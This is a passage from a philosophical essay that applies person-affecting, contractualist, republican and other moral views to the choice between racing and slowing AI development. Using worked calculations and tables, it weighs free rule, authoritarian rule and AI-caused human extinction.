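- the effect on people who exist in both
- the effect on equal numbers of the other people, who exist in only one option
- the welfare of any extra people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

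In symbols, let X be the option with at least as many people. The case for choosing X over Y has strength

[T(X) − T(Y)] + *n*[*w*(X) − *w*(Y)] + min(0, *k* × *w*(X)).

T is the total welfare of the people who exist either way. Suppose *n* people exist only in Y and *n* + *k* people exist only in X, and let *w* be the average lifetime welfare of these people in each option. We ought to choose X if the sum is positive and Y if it is negative. The rule uses averages because no particular people are the extra ones.

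This formula is from Thomas's 2019 working paper. According to a note accompanying it, the working paper contains some material on hard views that is not in the later journal article, though Thornley credits the article with all four combinations of hard or soft and narrow or wide.

Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live after us in both F and A, for 80 years each. As before, life has quality 1 in F and 0.8 in A, and 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left. Measured in years of free life, the rule gives:

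| Comparison | Gain for people alive today | Gain for later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F instead of A | 64 billion | 1.6 quadrillion | about 1.6 quadrillion |
| F instead of E | 320 billion | 0 | 320 billion |
| A instead of E | 256 billion | 0 | 256 billion |

Later people don't count in the second and third rows. Extinction leaves no later people to compare them with, so they are all extra people with good lives, whom the rule ignores. The first total is about 5,000 times the second.

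### Gaps that do not add up

Until now, an R above 1 has meant that authoritarian rule is worse than extinction. Here R is about 5,000, but according to the third row we ought to choose A over E, and the order is still F, A, E.

This can happen because the gaps don't add up. On this view, going from E to A gains 256 billion life-years and going from A to F gains another 1.6 quadrillion, but going straight from E to F gains only 320 billion. If each future had a value of its own, the last gain would equal the sum of the first two. The break-even formula assumes that each future has such a value, so it can't be trusted here.

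In the standard gamble, the result depends on how we describe racing. Slowing gives 50% F and 50% A, while racing gives 60% F, 30% A and 10% E. We could describe the change from slowing to racing as turning 20 percentage points of A into F and 10 points of F into E, or as turning 10 points of A into F and another 10 points of A into E. Both descriptions lead to the same probabilities, so they ought to give the same answer. But with the gaps in the table, racing is better by about 320 trillion life-years on the first description and by about 160 trillion on the second.

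On a narrow, hard view, the formula can favor the wrong policy. Suppose again that 1% of later lives are bad under A and 0.1% under F, at a quality of −0.5. As we saw earlier, this view then prefers slowing, because the extra good lives that slowing adds offset the extra bad ones. But the formula makes racing look like an easy choice, because F beats A by about 36 trillion life-years and beats extinction by 320 billion, a ratio of about 113. F's lead over A is so large because, when the two are compared directly, nothing offsets A's extra bad lives, since F has more happiness as well.

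In other cases there is no consistent order at all. Thomas gives an example with three options, in which Adam stands for the present generation:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | – | – |
| Option 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Option 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Option 2 beats option 1, because Adam is better off in option 2 and the two new people, Eve and Cain, have good lives. Option 3 beats option 2, because the same three people are better off on average. But on a hard view, option 1 beats option 3, because Adam is better off in option 1 and nobody is obliged to create Eve and Cain.

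Elections can produce the same kind of circle, when one majority prefers the first candidate to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. Thomas borrows a method from voting theory that takes into account how strong each preference is. It rules out option 2, because the reason for moving from 2 to 3 is much stronger than any of the reasons that lead from 3 back to 2. Options 1 and 3 are both acceptable. F, A and E don't form a circle, because F beats both A and E in a straight choice. Thomas thinks we ought to choose an option that beats all the others whenever there is one.

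The ranking of authoritarian rule and extinction can also depend on whether a free future is possible. On Meacham's view, we should minimise harm, where a person's harm is how far they fall short of the best they or their counterpart could have had. If all three futures are possible, authoritarian rule involves 1.6 quadrillion life-years of harm and extinction only 320 billion. If a free future is impossible, authoritarian rule involves no harm, while extinction still involves 256 billion life-years of it. A government that stopped believing it could win freedom for everyone would therefore have to start ranking extinction as more harmful than authoritarian rule.

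### The standard gamble on the wide, hard view

To handle risk, Thomas replaces the number of people with the expected number, and total welfare with expected total welfare, so the average *w* becomes expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. Thomas doesn't discuss dictatorship or racing, so the application below is not his.

| | Slowing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of free life for each person alive today | 36 | 33.6 |
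| Expected number of later people | 100 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Average quality of their lives | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Average welfare of an 80-year life | 72 | 74.7 |

Racing gives a higher average quality because two-thirds of the futures in which anyone survives are free, compared with half if the country slows down. The 10% chance of extinction doesn't lower the average, since extinction leaves nobody to include in it.

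Racing is therefore better for 90 trillion later people by about 2.7 years each, or 240 trillion years in total. Slowing is better for people alive today by 19.2 billion years in total. Racing ranks higher because its total gain is 12,500 times as large. Slowing also leads to 10 trillion more later lives in expectation, but the rule doesn't count them because they are good lives.

Given the same numbers, the total view and the present-only view both favor slowing. Surprisingly, the wide, hard view favors racing, even though it lies between them. The total view counts both the better lives that racing brings and the 10 trillion lives that it loses. The present-only view counts neither, and the wide, hard view counts only the better lives.

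Racing comes out ahead as long as more than about 8 billion later people, roughly one generation, would live under the regime if it won, so the result doesn't depend on an astronomically large future. On the total view, a dictatorship has to last for a large share of human history to be nearly as bad as extinction, but here a century is enough.

Wide, *soft* views permit either policy. The good lives that slowing adds are worth 720 trillion years, enough to justify the 240 trillion that later people lose. These views would require racing only if it were also better on the total view.

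### Whether this supports racing or counts against the view

Someone who holds the wide, hard view and accepts the numbers has a strong argument for racing, but the same view would also support much more reckless policies.

Suppose that racing had a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of leading to F. Any later people would all live in freedom, and the average quality of their lives would be 1 instead of 0.90. One per cent of 10¹⁴ people is a trillion, and at 8 years each they would gain 8 trillion years, while people alive today would lose about 285 billion. The rule would still favour racing, up to an extinction risk of about 99.96%.

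Or suppose that a government could slow down and also build a device that kills everyone if the authoritarian side is about to win. The country would then face a 50% chance of F and a 50% chance of extinction. The rule ranks A above extinction when those are the only two options. Yet it implies that the government ought to build the device, because doing so raises the average quality of later lives from 0.90 to 1.

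This verdict assumes that building the device would change who is later born. If the same people would be born in F with or without it, they would count as people who exist either way, and the rule would reject the device. It is very hard to believe that the morality of killing everyone could depend on whether the project changes who is later born, especially on a wide view, which was supposed to make such facts irrelevant.

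A defender might blame the version of the rule that covers risky choices. Thomas derives that version from three principles. Roughly, we should treat two choices alike if they offer each person the same chances, if they affect the same numbers of people in the same ways in every possible situation, or if one is just a larger copy of the other. He proves that these principles and the rule for choices without risk together determine the rule for choices under risk. So the defender has to drop one of the principles or change the risk-free rule.

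For example, the defender could compare the policies separately in each possible situation and then average the results. This would get rid of the device, because in the situation where it matters, people would be choosing between A and extinction. But racing would still rank higher in the standard gamble, by between 160 and 320 trillion years, depending on which of slowing's futures would have ended in extinction under racing.

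It seems more reasonable to count these results against the wide, hard view than to treat them as a discovery about AI policy. The view is meant to deny that we must create happy people. Under risk, it also treats a good future that never happens as irrelevant to the decision. A person can reject that implication and still believe that it matters a great deal whether later generations are free.

### Improving a future that will exist either way

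Greaves and MacAskill rely on a similar idea when they claim that their case for longtermism doesn't depend on the total view. They accept that, on person-affecting views, human extinction is "in itself at worst neutral" apart from the harm to people alive at the time. But advanced AI could leave a large population in existence and determine how well its members live. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to improve the lives of a large future population of roughly fixed size.

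Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that narrow views disagree. Some of these views hold that we can't compare two outcomes if they contain different people, which Greaves and MacAskill consider a good reason to reject those views. Wide views tend to agree with the total view about such cases. The total view would also give the 1.6 quadrillion years in the first row of the earlier table.

Thornley's *Summary* of their paper makes a slightly different case, based on reducing the chance that the far future contains many bad lives. This argument also works on many narrow views, since they count bad lives too.

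Thomas reaches a similar result by comparing three policies. The first leaves things as they are, with a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a "drab" future in which the average life is barely worth living. The second removes the risk of extinction, and the third replaces the drab future with a great one. The second and third require the same sacrifice from people alive today. Thomas assumes that the drab future would contain both good and bad lives, with enough bad ones to outweigh that sacrifice. Both hard views then require the third policy. The soft views permit either the second or the third, and none of the four views permits the first.

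On a wide view, these arguments are good reasons to care about preventing A, but they give much less support to racing. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is about populations of roughly the same size, and Thomas's third policy makes people alive today worse off without increasing the risk of extinction. But racing in the standard gamble reduces the expected number of future people by a tenth.

The arguments do support spending money on safer ways to prevent A. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least a thousandth of a percentage point. If the same amount reduced the chance of A by that much, then on a wide view every $100 would do as much good as saving 20 lives, even with only 10¹⁴ future people. That is 800 times the 0.025 lives they estimate malaria nets save for every $100. The AI estimate is little more than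 an informed guess, but even if it were 100 times too high, preventing A would still do more good than malaria nets.

### Thornley's dilemma

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that neither narrow nor wide views can be right. The case against narrow views adds a third option to the usual non-identity case:

1. Create Amy at level 1.
2. Create Bobby at level 100.
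3. Create both of them at level 10.

When only options 1 and 2 are available, narrow views permit either. When option 3 is added, option 1 seems wrong, because option 3 is better for Amy and gives Bobby a good life too. Option 3 also seems wrong, because option 2 is much better for Bobby and leaves nobody with a complaint. Only option 2 is then permissible, so adding an option that is itself wrong to choose has made option 1 wrong too. Thornley also finds this implausible, so narrow views imply at least one of three implausible verdicts.

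The third seems the easiest to accept, and Thomas's method already leads to it. There is a reason to move from option 1 to option 3 and a stronger one to move from option 3 to option 2, with no reason to move back, so only option 2 is acceptable. In elections, too, a candidate who can't win often changes who does. Still, it's odd that a parent's duties could depend on an option the parent would be wrong to take.

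Wide views have trouble when the choices come one at a time. Suppose someone first decides whether to create Amy at level 1, and later whether to create Bobby at level 100. They create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Each decision looks permissible on its own, because we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Yet the result is Amy without Bobby, which wide views forbid in a single choice. Thornley objects that our duties would then depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as whether we had a happier child many years earlier, or whether we make the choice by pulling one lever or two.

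A defender of wide views could reply that we should judge the whole plan. Someone who knew that both choices were coming, and meant to create Amy and not Bobby, chose a bad plan however many levers it took. This makes present duties depend on past actions, but promises do that too. The harder case is someone who creates Amy without knowing that a second choice is coming. Either they are allowed to decline to create Bobby, and the number of levers matters after all, or they now have a duty to create a happy person, which person-affecting views were supposed to deny. Thomas sets sequences of choices aside.

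Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024) argues that if person-affecting views are false, the world is probably spending far too little on preventing extinction. The 10 trillion lives that racing loses in the standard gamble would also count, and if they counted as much as improvements to other people's lives, slowing would again be better than racing.

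## Rights, freedom and loyalty to one's own country

The views compared so far all add up how well people's lives go, and they differ mainly over whose lives to include. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) doubts that people think about extinction this way. The end of the world would end all love and happiness, but also all torture and oppression. Few people who learned that it was coming would calculate whether it was bad on balance.

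Many people also think that rights limit what a government may do to achieve a better overall outcome, or that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. They can hold these beliefs without a theory about unborn people. To rank the three futures, they need to know whether an authoritarian future preserves the things that make extinction bad or wrong.

### Objections from people who exist

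The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that everyone affected would have to accept as reasonable. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain and death to people alive at the time, and traumatise them. Finneron-Burns counts only the pain, deaths and trauma, because only people who exist can object to anything. On this view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

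Each of the 8 billion people alive today would have a very strong objection to an AI that killed everyone. An authoritarian future preserves most of their lives, but its subjects can object too, including those born later. An earlier view counted later people's worse lives but not the lives that never happen. It put R above 4,000 because it added together the losses of 10¹⁴ people. Contractualists normally compare objections one person at a time, so the number of later subjects makes no difference.

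We can apply this to the standard gamble by multiplying each person's possible loss by the change in its probability. Racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death, and slowing adds 20 percentage points to the risk of living under the regime.

| Who objects | To what | Expected loss, in years of free life |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alive today, 40 years left | Racing | 4 |
| Newborn baby, 80 years left | Racing | 8 |
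| Average person alive today, quality 0.8 under A | Slowing | 1.6 |
| Person born later, 80 years at quality 0.8 | Slowing | 3.2 |
| Person with 40 years left whom the regime would persecute, quality −0.5 | Slowing | 12 |

If the regime persecutes nobody, the newborn has the strongest objection and slowing is better. If it persecutes people, the result depends on whether the victims know in advance that they will be persecuted. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of persecution, and an ordinary life under the regime otherwise, expects to lose only 2.6 years if the country slows down. But dissidents and members of hated minorities often know that the regime would persecute them, so they can raise the full objection.

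Some critics think contractualists could also let possible people object to never existing. Extinction would then face many more objections, but contractualists compare objections one at a time, so the number of objectors still would not decide the matter.

### What people want to outlast them

Scheffler asks what it would be like to know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He doubts that many people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be alive to see it.

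Part of the horror is that everyone you love would die too. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but most people sink into apathy and despair. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that real people in this situation would also lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Cancer researchers willingly work towards cures they won't live to see, but they would have less reason to do so if there would soon be no patients. Artists would lose their future audiences, and people who keep up a tradition would know it was about to end. Scheffler concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

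This is speculation, as Scheffler says. People in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, and a generation that always knew it was the last might cope better. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, but nobody has been able to test it.

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) gives four kinds of reasons for caring about later people: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reviewing the book, Greaves objects that if future people matter because they make our own lives more worthwhile, this is just self-interest, and it would be "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on it when quadrillions of lives are at stake. Scheffler denies that he means this. Greaves replies that this leaves only the observation that we do care about future people or the familiar moral claim that they matter. The observation is still important here, because a view that counts only living people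 can count their wish for humanity to continue.

A sudden AI catastrophe would leave people's hopes unfulfilled, but nobody would live through the despair of James's novel, because everyone would be dead. An authoritarian future would fulfil some of those hopes. There would still be patients for the cancer researcher to cure, but someone who had spent their life defending a free press would have worked for nothing. Scheffler notes that some people care about the survival of their nation almost as much as about the survival of their loved ones. They might feel that a conquered nation hadn't really survived. Scheffler himself wants the generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish, which a harsh regime would not provide.

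James's Britain is a dictatorship, and it is fairly popular because it promises freedom from fear, want and boredom. The characters find the dictatorship much easier to live with than having no successors. That seems a reasonable guess about people whom a regime leaves alone, though a novelist's guess isn't evidence about real people.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

*On the survival of humanity* (2017), by the philosopher Johann Frick, gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. Frick thinks our unusual capacities for thought, feeling and morality give humanity *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. The right response to something valuable is to preserve it. We can want humanity to last a very long time without wanting as many people as possible, just as a curator can want to preserve a great painting without wanting more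 paintings.

The human species survives in A, but whether A preserves all of this value may depend on what we mean by humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, if pressed, would say that it is simply all the humans now alive. They seem to mean something more like an institution, which is separate from its members. Frick leaves open what humanity's survival requires. If it requires keeping the capacities that make humanity valuable, a regime that engineered its subjects to be obedient and incurious could destroy humanity without killing anyone.

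Mogensen thinks philosophers have overstated this case for survival. G. A. Cohen, who defended a general bias towards keeping valuable things, did not extend it to unjust social arrangements, even if they have some good in them. Humans are also capable of great evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had lost its "worthy status". Anyone who values species for their own sake must also consider that humans have been wiping out other species for centuries. These are reasons to doubt that humanity deserves to be conserved no matter what, although very few people would agree with Nozick.

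The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong our species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. If so, the ranking depends on how much of what people care about would survive under A. Suppose that people value humanity's future *v* times as much as the rest of their own lives in freedom, and that A preserves a share *s* of what they value in that future. Taking the usual 0.8 for the quality of their own lives under A,

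R = [0.2 + *v*(1 − *s*)]/(1 + *v*).

If people care about humanity's future as much as about their own lives, *v* is 1. R then falls to 0.1 if A preserves everything they value in that future, and rises to 0.35 if A preserves half of it. Racing is better in the standard gamble only if A preserves less than a fifth of it. Even for people who care only about humanity's future, A would have to destroy more than half of what they value in it for racing to be better. So Frick's argument nearly always favours slowing, while Scheffler's could favour racing for people whose hopes all depend on political freedom.

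### Comfortable subjects

Suppose the regime shares new medicine, rarely arrests anyone and leaves most people alone, and that life under it is as pleasant as life in F. If only welfare counts, R is 0.

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would still object to the regime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of why, in which slaves have a well-meaning master who mostly leaves them alone but has the right to whip them whenever he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to accept. Republicans instead define freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has arbitrary power over you. Pettit (2024) writes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a free person is not subject to the will of anyone else, "even a benevolent other".

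On this definition, a kind dictator with AI police is worse in one way than a cruel dictator who still needs human soldiers, because how the kind dictator treats people depends entirely on that dictator's mood.

However, a freer future could contain domination too. Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a friendly superintelligence would make us its slaves, because freedom requires a kind of equality that we would lack with it, just as pets lack it with even the most loving owners. Humans stay in charge in F, so Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But someone would control the AI, and if voters or courts couldn't stop them from abusing it, everyone else would live under a master. This would make F more like A and lower R.

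Republicans consider non-domination the most important political value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it is less clear what this implies about death. If the aim were to minimize domination, extinction would be the best outcome, since no one would be left to dominate or be dominated, but no sensible republican wants that. If the aim is to maximize the years people live in freedom, extinction and permanent dictatorship both score zero, so R is 1 and racing is better.

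But people who survive under a dictatorship may become free again. If we count only free years, R is the share of their remaining lives that people would spend under the regime. For someone with 40 years left, racing is better only if the regime would last more than 20 years. AI might well help it last that long.

Counting only free years makes a life under a master worth nothing to the person living it. Republicans don't think this about slaves. They want to free slaves for the slaves' own sake, and killing them would not do that. More plausibly, domination makes each year of life worse, in addition to any hardship. Hardship already lowers the quality of life to 0.8, and domination would have to lower it by another 0.3 before racing became better. The average person would then have to be willing to give up 12 of their 40 years to avoid having a master, on top of 8 to avoid the hardship.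 Some people would make that trade, but it is a lot to assume about everyone.

### Risking the lives of people abroad

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes domination as feeling that you will "sink or swim" depending on what other people decide, and that you can do nothing about it. Most people in the world would be in this position if the United States races, because about 96% of the world's population lives in other countries and cannot vote out the government that takes the risk. Of the 800 million expected deaths that racing adds in the standard gamble, about 766 million would therefore be foreigners.

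An American president could reply that slowing down also puts these people at risk without asking them, since it makes dictatorship more likely. This is true, and no policy would get everyone's consent. The average person does better if the United States slows down, so they would probably refuse the risk of racing. Someone whom the regime would persecute, with a quality of life of −0.5 under it, would probably accept that risk, because they can expect the equivalent of 18 more years of free life with racing and 10 with slowing.

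However, most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to protect them. If the United States slows down and a rival then enslaves the world, the rival has done the enslaving. If the United States races and its AI kills everyone, American companies have done the killing with their government's support, even though nobody intended it. We do allow people to impose small risks on each other, but a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is very different from the chance of a plane crashing into a house, which is tiny and falls on people who can also benefit from flying.

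The duty to resist tyranny limits how strict this constraint can be. Most people accept that a country may defend itself in war, even though its army will certainly kill some innocent people, but they also think the deaths must be proportionate to what the war protects. Similarly, a hostage may shoot a kidnapper, but blowing up a gas main with a one-in-ten chance of killing the whole town would be much harder to defend, even if the kidnapper planned to take over the town next.

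One way to include both duties is to give the harm we cause more weight than the harm we fail to prevent. If deaths from racing count *k* times as much, racing is better in the standard gamble only if R is above 0.5 × *k*. Doubling their weight raises the threshold to 1, so racing is justified only if life under the regime is worse than death. In the earlier example of a regime that withheld life-extending medicine, R was 0.98 without discounting, which is just below the new threshold.

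The constraint applies to whatever risk the United States adds by racing. A supporter of racing might call it irrelevant because China would take the same risk anyway. If that were so, American racing would add little risk, and the 10 points in the standard gamble would be too high, but the constraint would still apply to the risk it did add. An agreement to slow down together would come closer to consent, at least between the governments that signed it, although most of the world would still have no say.

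### Counting fellow citizens more

Governments don't give foreigners the same weight as their own citizens, as both Bostrom and a critic of his 2026 paper agreed. The paper counts all existing people equally, and the critic complained that nobody should base policy on its assumptions. Bostrom replied that governments' concern is usually even narrower. They give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and "relatively little" to people now living in other countries. The critic pointed out that governments do plan for later generations of their own citizens, for example when they store nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend much more on people alive now, and may even leave later generations worse off by running up debts.

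Counting one's own citizens more than foreigners can make a big difference to R, because extinction would kill everyone but the citizens of a free country have more liberty to lose under A. Suppose that A would lower the quality of life of 340 million Americans from 1 to 0.4 and everyone else's from 1 to about 0.82, which keeps the world average at 0.8. Americans would lose their elections, courts and free press, and the regime might punish them for having been its main rival. The table gives R for an American government that gives its own citizens extra weight.

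| Weight of a citizen compared with a foreigner | R | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Slowing |
| 10 | 0.31 | Slowing |
| 50 | 0.47 | Slowing |
| 100 | 0.52 | Racing |
| Foreigners don't count | 0.60 | Racing |

Racing becomes better once a citizen counts for about 72 times as much as a foreigner. Governments often act as if the ratio were higher. The US Department of Transportation will spend $7 million to save a citizen's life. A government that does this but won't pay for malaria nets abroad is acting as if a citizen were worth over a thousand foreigners. Such comparisons are rough, since the United States does pay for some health programmes abroad and voters may doubt that they work.

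A government's partiality toward its own citizens makes no difference unless they would lose more than other people. If everyone's quality of life fell to 0.8, R would be 0.2 whatever weight the government gave to foreigners. If Americans' quality of life fell to 0.5, R could not exceed 0.5, and even a government that cared only about Americans would have no reason to prefer racing.

Even people who accept strong partiality usually think it has limits. Parents may feed their own children before anyone else's, but they may not put their neighbours' children in serious danger to give their own a better life. Similarly, a government's special duties to its citizens could justify spending more on their freedom than on anyone else's without justifying a large risk of killing foreigners.

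China's leaders may also reason in this way. They could put their own country first, and fear American domination whether or not ordinary Chinese people would lose by it. Suppose that if the United States races, China responds by racing harder. This restores China's even chance of winning and adds another 10 points of extinction risk. The chances are then 40% F, 40% A and 20% E. For Americans with 40 years left, who would have a quality of life of 0.4 under A, the results are:

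| | Expected years of free life |
|---|---|
| United States slows down | 28.0 |
| United States races and China doesn't respond | 28.8 |
| United States races and China responds | 22.4 |

Racing gives each American less than one extra year if China doesn't respond and takes away more than five years if it does. Even a government that cares only about Americans should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that China will respond is greater than one in eight.

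## How bad oppression is compared with death

On views that count only living people, the choice between slowing and racing has depended mostly on assuming that life under A has quality 0.8, which makes R 0.2. Racing becomes better in the standard gamble if the true quality is below 0.5. To judge whether the quality is that low, we need to know how much people lose by dying and how much they lose by living under a dictatorship.

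### What people lose by dying

The calculations so far are based on the *deprivation account*, the view that death is bad for people because it takes away good years they would otherwise have had. This account explains why it is usually worse to die at 20 than at 90, and why someone whose future held only agony might lose nothing by dying.

It also implies that the worst age to die is just after birth, which many people doubt. A newborn has more years to lose than a 20-year-old, but has no plans and will remember nothing of this time. Jeff McMahan's *time-relative account* fits that doubt by giving a lost year less weight if the person who dies has only weak psychological ties, such as memories, intentions and character, to the person who would have lived it.

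This can raise R, because someone who survives under A becomes that older person, while someone who dies never does. Being arrested at 50 is no less bad for someone because they have little in common with the baby they once were. So it seems reasonable to discount the years lost to extinction but count years of oppression in full. If a lost year has an average weight of *c*, R is 0.2/*c*. For a newborn with 80 years ahead and a weight of 0.25, the loss from extinction is equivalent to 20 years and the loss from A to 16, so R is 0.8.

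Adults have much stronger ties to their future selves. For someone with 40 years left, those ties would have to weaken by about 5.5% a year for *c* to fall to 0.4, the point at which racing breaks even.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies. He argued that death hasn't come while we are alive, and that once it comes we no longer exist to mind it. On this view, a painless extinction harms nobody, and a frightening one harms people only through the fear it causes.

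| View of death | What extinction costs the average person | R |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | 40 years | 0.20 |
| Time-relative, average weight 0.8 | 32 years | 0.25 |
| Time-relative, average weight 0.4 | 16 years | 0.50 |
| Epicurean, after a week of terror | 2 weeks | about 200 |

(The last row assumes that a week of terror is as bad as a week of free life is good.)

Someone can accept that nobody loses by never being born and still reject the similar Epicurean argument that nobody loses by dying. A person who dies has existed, so we can compare the life they had with the longer one they would have had. An Epicurean also has to say that a painless murder doesn't harm its victim, which very few people believe. Nor can an Epicurean use life-extending medicine as a reason to race, since on this view nobody loses by dying at 80 either.

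### Lives worse than death

A person's remaining life is worse than death if the bad still to come outweighs the good. This can be true even of someone who has already had many happy decades. Under A, it would probably be true of people the regime tortures and of many people in labour camps with no prospect of release, but probably not of most others. McMahan thought most people in the West would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people who lived under it did.

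Suppose 1% of the world's population is in camps, at a quality of −1. Another 29% live in fear or poverty, at 0.7, and the remaining 70% are mostly left alone, at 0.95. The average is

0.01 × (−1) + 0.29 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.858,

and R is 0.14. That is lower than the baseline, even though 80 million people are living through something worse than death. If the camps grow and everyone else stays in the same proportions, R rises as follows.

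| Share of people in camps | Average quality | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 47% | about 0 | about 1 |

Racing breaks even when one person in five is in a camp, and A becomes as bad as extinction when nearly half of humanity is. For comparison, Soviet labour camps and colonies held about 2.5 million people at their peak in the early 1950s, about 1.4% of the Soviet population.

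These results depend on how bad the camps are. With 1% of people in them, racing would break even if each year in a camp were as bad as 37 years of free life are good. At 87 years, A would be as bad as extinction. Few people would say hunger and forced labour are that bad, but some would say continuous torture is, and for them even a small number of victims could determine the ranking.

McMahan offers another reason to doubt that domination could be worse than annihilation. People who would rather die than live under the regime could still choose death, whereas a war also kills those who wanted to live. He considers this the answer that takes liberty seriously, since it leaves the choice to each person. If everyone in the camps could make that choice, nobody's remaining life would count for less than zero, and A could never be worse than extinction for living people. But prisoners often can't,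 and a regime that watches them constantly could prevent it. They may also have children whom the regime would punish for it. In the first row of the table, the difference is small anyway, since the average rises only from 0.858 to 0.868.

### How many people have freedom to lose

Most people already live under authoritarian governments. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks thousands of experts to score every country's political system. Based on these scores, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies 74% of the world's population, or 6 billion people, as living in autocracies. That 74% is made up of 28% in closed autocracies such as China and 46% in countries that hold elections, but not free and fair ones. Only 26% live in democracies, including 7% in liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and legislatures to restrain the government. The United States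 lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years.

So about a quarter of humanity lives in a democracy and could lose it. How much everyone else would lose under A depends on what they would have gained in F. Suppose life has quality 0.8 in a closed autocracy, 0.9 in an autocracy with elections and 1 in a democracy, which makes today's world average about 0.9. If F gave everyone democracy, R would be 0.2. If the free side won but today's governments stayed in place, R would be 0.11, though that outcome would hardly count as F.

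McMahan similarly thought that life in a Soviet-dominated world might be no worse for many people than the life they already had. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the American-backed Shah.

These categories are a crude guide to how well people live. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people are counted among those who lost them. It would be odd to conclude that life in India suddenly became a tenth worse. But Indians still have opposition parties that win elections, which a regime with AI police would not allow. They could therefore lose a great deal under A, even though their country already counts as an autocracy.

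### What past dictatorships did to living people

The worst dictatorships kill their subjects as well as oppressing them. China's famine of 1959–61, which followed the Great Leap Forward, killed between 15 and 45 million people, or 2–7% of the population. A worldwide famine that killed the same share of people would add only 0.02 to 0.07 to R. The Khmer Rouge killed a far larger share, about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years. On a world scale, that would make R about 0.2 before counting any harm to the survivors. If the survivors' lives had a quality of 0.6, R would be 0.52, and racing would be slightly better.

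Democracies have a much better record on mass killing, as we saw earlier, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. But we can't infer from this how likely a given dictatorship is to kill on this scale. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies today, and very few of them are doing anything like what the Khmer Rouge did.

Happiness surveys have ranked China anywhere from the middle to the top of the world's countries, but people may not answer honestly if they fear their government.

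The record may also understate how bad life would be under a regime with advanced AI. The Khmer Rouge fell when Vietnam invaded, but nobody could rescue the subjects of a regime that ruled the whole world, and they would have nowhere to flee. Past rulers also needed farmers, workers and soldiers, which gave them some reason to keep most people alive and reasonably healthy. A ruler whose machines did all the work would have less reason to do so.

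Other differences point towards milder rule. Stalin's police arrested huge numbers of people who were no threat to him, partly because the police had little idea who was. Better surveillance might let a regime arrest fewer innocent people. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, so the state took grain that people needed to eat. AI monitoring should make that mistake much less likely. If AI makes the regime enormously rich, feeding everyone would cost it almost nothing.

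AI therefore makes both a comfortable dictatorship and a monstrous one easier to run. The expected quality of life under A depends on how likely the monstrous one is. Suppose life under A has a 90% chance of quality 0.9 and a 10% chance of quality −1. The expected quality is then 0.71, and R is 0.29. Racing breaks even if the chance of the monstrous version is about 21%.

### What people would trade for free elections

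Another way to estimate the harm is to ask what people would accept in exchange for their freedom. In spring 2025, Adsera, Arenas and Boix ran an online experiment in eight countries, with about 2,000 people in most of them (*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, 2026). Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary societies and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The societies varied randomly in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, healthcare, safety at night, whether effort or connections mattered more for success, and whether people chose the government in free elections.

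Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices. Free elections raised the chance that someone would pick a society by about 9 percentage points in urban China, 10 in urban India, 15 in Singapore and 19 in the Philippines. The increase was around 25 points in Mexico, South Africa and the United States, and 49 in Argentina. The effect of safety varied less between countries. If people could walk alone at night without fear on 25 more days in every 100, the chance of picking that society rose by 10 to 15 points nearly everywhere, so this change mattered more than elections in urban China and less in the United States.

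The experiment also measured how much extra income people would need to give up free elections. The average American would need two to three times the national average income. In China, a quarter to a third of the national average was enough.

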